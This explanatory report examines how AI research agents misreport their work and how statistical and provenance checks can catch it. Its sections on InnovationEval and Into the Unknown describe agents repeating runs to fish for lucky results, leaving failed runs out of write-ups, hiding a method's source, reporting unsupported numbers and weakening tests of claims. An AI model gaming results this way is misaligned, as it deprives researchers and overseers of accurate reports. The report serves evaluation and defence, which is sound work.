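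Some selective reporting was built into the software. Both systems use an automatic judge with access to test results to decide which experiment to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave the judges sets of five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist's judge never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's judge chose it 1% of the time before the swap and 10% afterwards. Selecting experiments this way can inflate the reported result without any intent on the part of the language model writing the paper.

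### Fishing for a lucky run

Newer agents have also picked out their best results, and in Owen and Bye's InnovationEval they wrote down why. In this evaluation, described earlier, agents tried to match a training method from a paper they hadn't seen. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, no internet access and a strong existing baseline to beat. Their score was the share of SDPO's gain over the baseline that they achieved.

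Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, Sol's share fell to the 15% given earlier. Fable's method gave no improvement.

Both agents had reported better results than these. After struggling to make progress, they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up entirely.

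Leaving runs out of a write-up can make a result look like much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the agent reports success if the gain is at least 1.5 points. A useless method will pass about 7% of the time on a single run, but 50% of the time if the agent makes ten runs and reports the best. A method with a true gain of 1.5 points will pass 50% of the time on a single run and nearly always on the best of ten. The likelihood ratio of a reported success therefore falls from about 7.5 to 2. If the write-up doesn't mention the other nine runs, the reader will use 7.5.

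Repeating a run is good practice if the agent reports the average. These agents repeated their runs, which could have shown how noisy their results were, but they used the repeats to make the results look better.

The write-ups also gave a false impression of where the methods came from. Both described in detail new mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had built on. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups were not directly untrue. Checking each sentence against the logs might therefore have revealed nothing wrong.

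### Are newer models improving?

*MLR-Bench* (2025) had agents propose their own machine-learning ideas and write full papers about them. Lee and colleagues cite its finding that roughly 80% of tasks given to coding agents ended in fabricated or invalidated results. In 2026, 84% of papers failed the integrity gate, but the two figures can't show a trend because the evaluations set different tasks and counted different faults. The 2026 gate also rejects a paper for a single number that doesn't match the logs.

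Comparing models within *Into the Unknown* is more informative, because they all worked on the same problems.

| Model | Papers that passed on integrity, out of 15 | Integrity conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% |
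| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI each did clearly better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 met fewer of the conditions than Opus 4.8 did, so progress was uneven, but the recent gains are large. GPT-6 Astra also produced the only submission of the 135 that passed on both integrity and completeness.

The main doubt about this ranking is that GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. Lee and colleagues chose it because its verdicts were more consistent. It gave the same integrity verdict all four times on 86.5% of a sample of submissions, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. A consistent judge can still favour papers like its own. The scientists who set the problems read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their opinions on whether a paper had met its goal. But those papers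 came from three other models, and the scientists did not compare them with the logs, so this agreement doesn't settle whether the judge assessed the integrity of its own papers fairly.

GPT-6 Astra's record is less reassuring in Owen and Bye's evaluation. It was probably trained on data that included the SDPO paper, and it got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. It also searched the starting code for the method's name. But it did not mention SDPO or say that its method had a source. An agent can report numbers that all match the logs and still leave out the fact that would most change a reader's view of the result.

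### Deception, carelessness or poor records

An agent can produce an inaccurate paper by knowingly making false claims, by not checking its claims, or by doing the work but keeping poor records. In all three cases, the paper would not match the files.

In *Into the Unknown*, required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, including plans written before the experiments and logs for each random seed. Poor record-keeping could explain some of the integrity failures, because an accurate number with no log entry breaks the rules. It could also explain some contradictions, if an agent repeated an experiment and updated the paper but not the log, but it is a poor explanation for a run that never started.

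Carelessness explains many of the cases better than deception does. Fable's "41/41" checker misled the agent as well as the reader. In the measurement task, Claude Opus 4.8 once recorded that it had abandoned the method in its registered plan, then wrote "I misremembered" when it found that the plan had specified the method it used. This mistake made the work look worse than it was, which an agent trying to deceive would have no reason to do.

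If most of an agent's errors make its results look better, that is weaker evidence of deception than it seems, because the agent may simply check disappointing results more closely. Suppose a careless agent makes 50 errors that improve its results and 50 that worsen them. If it fixes 80% of the errors that worsen its results but only 20% of those that improve them, 40 of the 50 remaining errors improve its results, even though the agent never meant to mislead anyone.

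An agent's written reasoning can narrow the possible explanations for its behaviour. In InnovationEval, both agents recognised that the repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores and did them anyway, so ignorance is not a good explanation. It is still unclear why they said so little about the runs in their write-ups. Owen and Bye don't decide between intentional cheating, real confusion and incoherent behaviour.

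Some evidence is more favourable to the agents. Huxiu reports that the agent system in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations could spot its own fabrications and didn't exploit loopholes in the task. That system ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model whose 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* all failed on integrity. The scaffold may explain some of the difference, since the shadow evaluations gave the agent several automatic reviewers.

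Chance may also have played a part, because there were only two shadow evaluations. In *Into the Unknown*, 9 of Claude Opus 4.8's 15 papers contained claims of work that the model had not completed. At that rate, two papers would both be free of such claims 16% of the time. The good behaviour in the shadow evaluations is therefore only modest evidence that the model reports its work accurately in general.

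If the overnight report gives the wrong number of prompts, the evidence is weaker than it looks, whether the agent lied or lost count. The cause matters less to the reader than to the team that has to prevent the next mistake. Better logging would help an agent that loses track of its work, and a checklist taken from the original plan would have caught Fable's four missing runs. Neither would be enough if the agent knowingly leaves things out and also writes the log and the checklist.

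## Can checks restore the lost evidence at a lower price?

The overnight team can correct its automatic grader's result without paying people to check all 4,000 answers. People can check a small sample, and the team can use their checks to measure how far off the grader is.

### Correcting a grader with a few human labels

Suppose 20% of the large model's answers are false, and the grader misses 30% of those but never marks a true answer false. After grading 10,000 answers, the agent would report an error rate of about 14%, which is 6 percentage points too low, with a standard error of only 0.35 percentage points.

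Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general way to correct such errors. A model labels N cases, and both the model and people label another n. Write f for the model's label and y for the human one. Then

estimate = (average of f over the N cases) + (average of y − f over the n cases)

In the example, people who check 100 more answers will find, on average, that the grader's rate is 6 points too low, so the corrected estimate averages 20%. Its standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 4.0 for the 100 human labels alone. The confidence intervals are valid no matter how poor the model's labels are, but better labels make them narrower.

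To see how much the grader's accuracy matters, take a case in which about half the answers are false and the grader errs equally often in both directions. The standard error is

√(Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n)

Here Var(f) is 0.25, and Var(y − f) is the share of answers the grader gets wrong. The table assumes 100 human labels and 10,000 model labels.

| Labels used | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
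|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.050 | 100 |
| With a grader that is right 90% of the time | 0.032 | 244 |
| With a grader that is right 70% of the time | 0.055 | 83 |

Correcting for the worse grader's errors adds more noise than the extra cases remove, because those errors have a variance of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the human labels. In this example, a grader has to be right slightly more than 75% of the time to help.

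*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying f by a weight λ in both averages. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out. The best weight here is about 0.79 for the better grader and 0.40 for the worse one. With these weights, the two combinations are equivalent to 273 and 119 human labels, so even the worse grader helps a little.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few human labels, however many cases the model has labelled. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that when human labels are scarce, the weighted method can do worse than using those labels alone. More model labels don't make up for the scarcity. Even with an unlimited number of them, the better grader's combination would be worth 278 human labels instead of 273.

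The method could save a lot of work in the team's experiment. If the grader misses 30% of false answers in both conditions, about 760 human-checked answers and 20,000 graded ones per condition would match the precision of 2,000 human-checked answers. One person could do the checking in a little over three weeks instead of more than eight.

The answers people check must be a random sample of the ones the claim is about. Suppose switching the feature off leaves the rate of false answers at 20% but makes the model hedge more, and the grader then misses 60% of false answers instead of 30%. The grader's figure would fall from 14% to 8%. If people checked only answers from the unmodified model, they would add 6 points to both figures and report a fall from 20% to 14%. If they checked answers from both conditions, they would add 12 points to the second figure and find no fall.

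For the same reason, human labels on the small model's answers show how often the grader is wrong about that model but can't correct for the switch from the large model. The method corrects for a swap only if the team takes at least a few of the measurements that the proxy replaced.

Researchers already use prediction-powered inference with language-model graders. In one test, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to R-Judge, a benchmark on which the model's verdicts were off by about 13 points. Intervals based only on those verdicts were the narrowest but invalid. The corrected 90% intervals were valid, and 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from human labels alone. Narrowing the intervals that much with human labels alone would take roughly 40% to 55% more labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts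 the formula to rankings, where people judge individual documents but the score covers a whole query's results.

### Tracing a number to its run

Correcting the grader helps little if the number in the report came from another experiment. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond fabrication*, using the papers from *Into the Unknown*, most of which had failed that study's integrity gate. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or otherwise not results. Of the other 211 numbers, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files, 47 appeared there only for a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source in the files.

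Most of the unsupported numbers were therefore real values that the papers had mislabeled. Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at about four in five, after adjusting for how they had chosen the sample. One paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Other papers reported one seed's result as an average over three seeds, or the baseline's score as the new method's.

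Searching the files for a reported number usually misses this kind of error, and in the labelled samples it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the files. For instance, it matched a paper's "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 to a file entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. The checker then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered values and certifies the number only if the unaltered value matches better than all of them.

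People judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers traceable. On papers held out for the final test, the checker certified only 23% of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too. These figures give certification a likelihood ratio of roughly 10 in favour of a number being traceable, though this estimate rests on only two mistakes among 29 certified numbers. Failure to certify has a ratio of about 0.7, so it is little reason for suspicion.

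A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. The two work better together. On claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers for integrity. It passed 12, twice as many as the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, so the pass rate depends heavily on which model does the grading. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism by an OpenAI judge is unlikely to explain all of those agents' lead.

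Agents could avoid many of these errors by inserting numbers from result files instead of retyping them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) requires a single program that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without using an AI model. To keep failed runs from disappearing, the software behind *LoopTitan* (2026) creates a record for each run before the run gets a processor. Its archive has 482 records, including 31 for runs that failed or were stopped. Such records would make it harder for an agent to hide nine disappointing runs and report only the tenth.

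### Running the work again

A correctly copied number can still come from faulty code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. One part checks whether the plan, code and conclusions agree. Another repeats the experiment without access to the original report, so it can't copy the answers. A third tests whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

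The test of MechEvalAgent covered 30 pieces of research: ten replications by agents, ten open-ended studies by agents and ten projects by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, often because the code wouldn't run. MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and 51 that they missed.

In one study, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent's replication got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs. The original agent had computed the correlation on only a subset of the examples without disclosing it. The replication exposed this omission even though the full result was better than the reported one.

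When the evaluator could read the code but not run it, or read only the report, agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. Both limited versions tended to mark too many items as failures. This fits the lower scores ResearchArena's papers received from reviewers with access to the files, but also suggests that reading the files may not be enough.

The 51 additional failures call for some caution. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted an item as a failure if any run failed it, which raises the count. The experts were three of the paper's own researchers, and each study had only one expert assessor. They did rate the quality of the agent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 on every dimension.

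### Turning a claim into a test

Rerunning a paper's code doesn't show whether the results support the paper's claim. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces ARATest to check this. An agent first states which quantities the claim compares, in which cases, and how large a difference counts. A fixed program then decides whether the claim holds, fails or remains undecided. The program can apply the same rule to reported results and new runs.

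Of 243 claims from 33 research records, He and colleagues could turn 54 into faithful tests with usable evidence. Most of the others needed a different kind of verification. Of the 54, 32 held, 8 failed and 14 remained undecided. Half of the failures came from mistakes in the records or tests rather than in the source papers. Two of the failures revealed errors in published papers, which their authors confirmed. One paper claimed that its method trained 8.4 times faster than a rival, but the training times in its own table, 5,128.3 and 592.1, give a ratio of 8.66.

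He and colleagues also altered numbers in tables from two papers to create 553 errors. ARATest found all of them, while a language model found 342 without a calculator and 319 with one. In many of its misses, the model rejected the claim because of a different error. ARATest took 1.7 seconds per check and the model took about 15. The comparison assumes that someone has already translated the claim correctly, which is often harder than checking it.

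To get fresh evidence, agents ran six tests on the released code of two papers. Four claims held and two remained undecided. The tests included controls that a broken experiment should fail. For example, one control checked whether a method for detecting differences between two datasets made fewer detections when the labels were shuffled. One of the undecided tests showed that the released code used a different setting from the paper's. Switching to the paper's setting lowered the detection rate by about 4 percentage points.

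Unattended testing worked less well. Only 7 of 60 scheduled runs returned complete reports, and some of those reused the original seed or data order. So the agents that were supposed to gather new evidence sometimes swapped it for cheaper evidence themselves.

An agent can also write a test that is weaker than the claim it checks. In a trial with a smaller version of ARATest, the agent translated 24 claims, and an AI reviewer withdrew five translations because they had changed the claim. In some cases the agent had replaced a specific ratio with the weaker claim that one number was larger than another. No person reviewed the translations, so other such changes may have gone unnoticed.

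### When agents check other agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest trial of agents checking one another. In it, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing and reviewing studies, mostly about small language models. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Agents recomputed headline findings from those files and confirmed every claim they tested.

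The agents did much worse at judging written arguments. At a journal the agents founded, referees who saw only the text spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions described the limitation. The objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely when the flaw was present as when it had been corrected. Such referees also penalise an agent for declaring a swap.

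Running code made the referees' criticism far more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of their objections into programs and ran them on the studies' data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 cases where the referee had called the objection major, and in 24 of the 120 called minor. Separately, an agent editor read the code of three submissions and found that each didn't match its paper's claims. An agent that saw the editor's warning checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

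Even when the numbers were accurate, agents often drew the wrong conclusion. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, agents treated this as proof that there was no effect. Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots, so adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured system for replicating results. Both findings are based on ratings that two language models gave from the text alone, so they are weaker evidence of rigour than the checks that ran code.

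Mistaken criticism also takes up experts' time. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes a list of 872 alleged major errors in astrophysics papers, which someone compiled using Claude Opus 5.5. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey examined a few of them. The first was a somewhat generous description of a result that the evidence supported, not an error. People then had to spend time correcting the AI's list.

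### What the checks cost

The cheapest checks use only text or stored results. The last row of the table is the invented example in which the grader misses 30% of false answers.

| Check | Cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the text by an agent | About 4 cents per review | Weaknesses visible in the text, whether or not the paper admits them |
| ARATest on stored results | 1.7 seconds per check | Claims that contradict their own evidence |
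| Full evaluation of an interpretability study by a person | 2.2 hours | Broken code, results that don't repeat, findings that don't carry over |
| People checking about 760 answers per condition | About 127 hours | The grader's errors in the team's own experiment |

The price of finding errors is falling quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested language models on errors in economic policy papers. The share of errors that the best model found rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, and the lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. But the 99% applies only to papers with a single error and doesn't account for false alarms.

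Cheaper checks help only with the problems they can detect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the overnight agent would report a positive result whatever its runs showed. This lowers the likelihood ratio of a reported positive from 18 to 2.8 for the $10,000 target experiment, and from 2.24 to 1.5 for one run of the weaker-link proxy. A perfect check of the records would restore both ratios, but it couldn't raise the proxy's ratio above 2.24.

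Provenance shows that a number is real and came from the stated run, but not that the run was a good test of the claim. The overnight report could pass every check of its numbers and code, and the team still wouldn't know whether the small model resembles the large one. MechEvalAgent's tests on new models address part of this problem, but a checker with little computing power will probably choose another small model. POPPER relied on a language model to make a similar judgement about whether a test bears on the hypothesis.

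### A model declaration

The team can judge the fit only if it knows about the swap. In *LoopTitan*, researchers approve a specification of what each study compares and which settings must stay the same. An agent must stop if it can't meet those conditions without changing the comparison. Under that rule, the overnight agent would have stopped when it couldn't run the large model. If the team had allowed it to continue, the agent could have put this declaration at the top of its report. The reasons and records in it are invented.

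| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | Switching off the feature makes the 70-billion-parameter model give fewer false answers, as judged by people. |
| Experiment requested | Run 2,000 conversations with the feature on and off, and have people check all 4,000 answers. |
| Experiment run | I used 50 prompts and a 2-billion-parameter model with a similar-looking feature. A language model graded the answers. I used gradients to estimate how switching the feature off would change the probability of the answers graded false. I did not switch it off. |
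| Reasons for the changes | The large model did not fit in memory, and nobody was available overnight to check answers. I had no good reason to use gradients, since switching the feature off would have taken less computation. |
| Timing | I made all these changes before seeing any results. The time-stamped plan records them. |
| Other runs | One run crashed before producing a result. I made no others. The log includes both runs. |
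| Evidence that the substitutes work | None. Nobody has compared the two models' features, the gradient estimate with a real intervention, or the grader with people on these answers. |
| Conclusion supported | In the small model, the gradient estimate suggests that switching off this feature would make answers that the grader marks false less likely. |
| Conclusion not supported | I have not shown that switching off the feature reduces false answers in either model. |
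| Source of the numbers | One script regenerates every number in this report from the saved results. |
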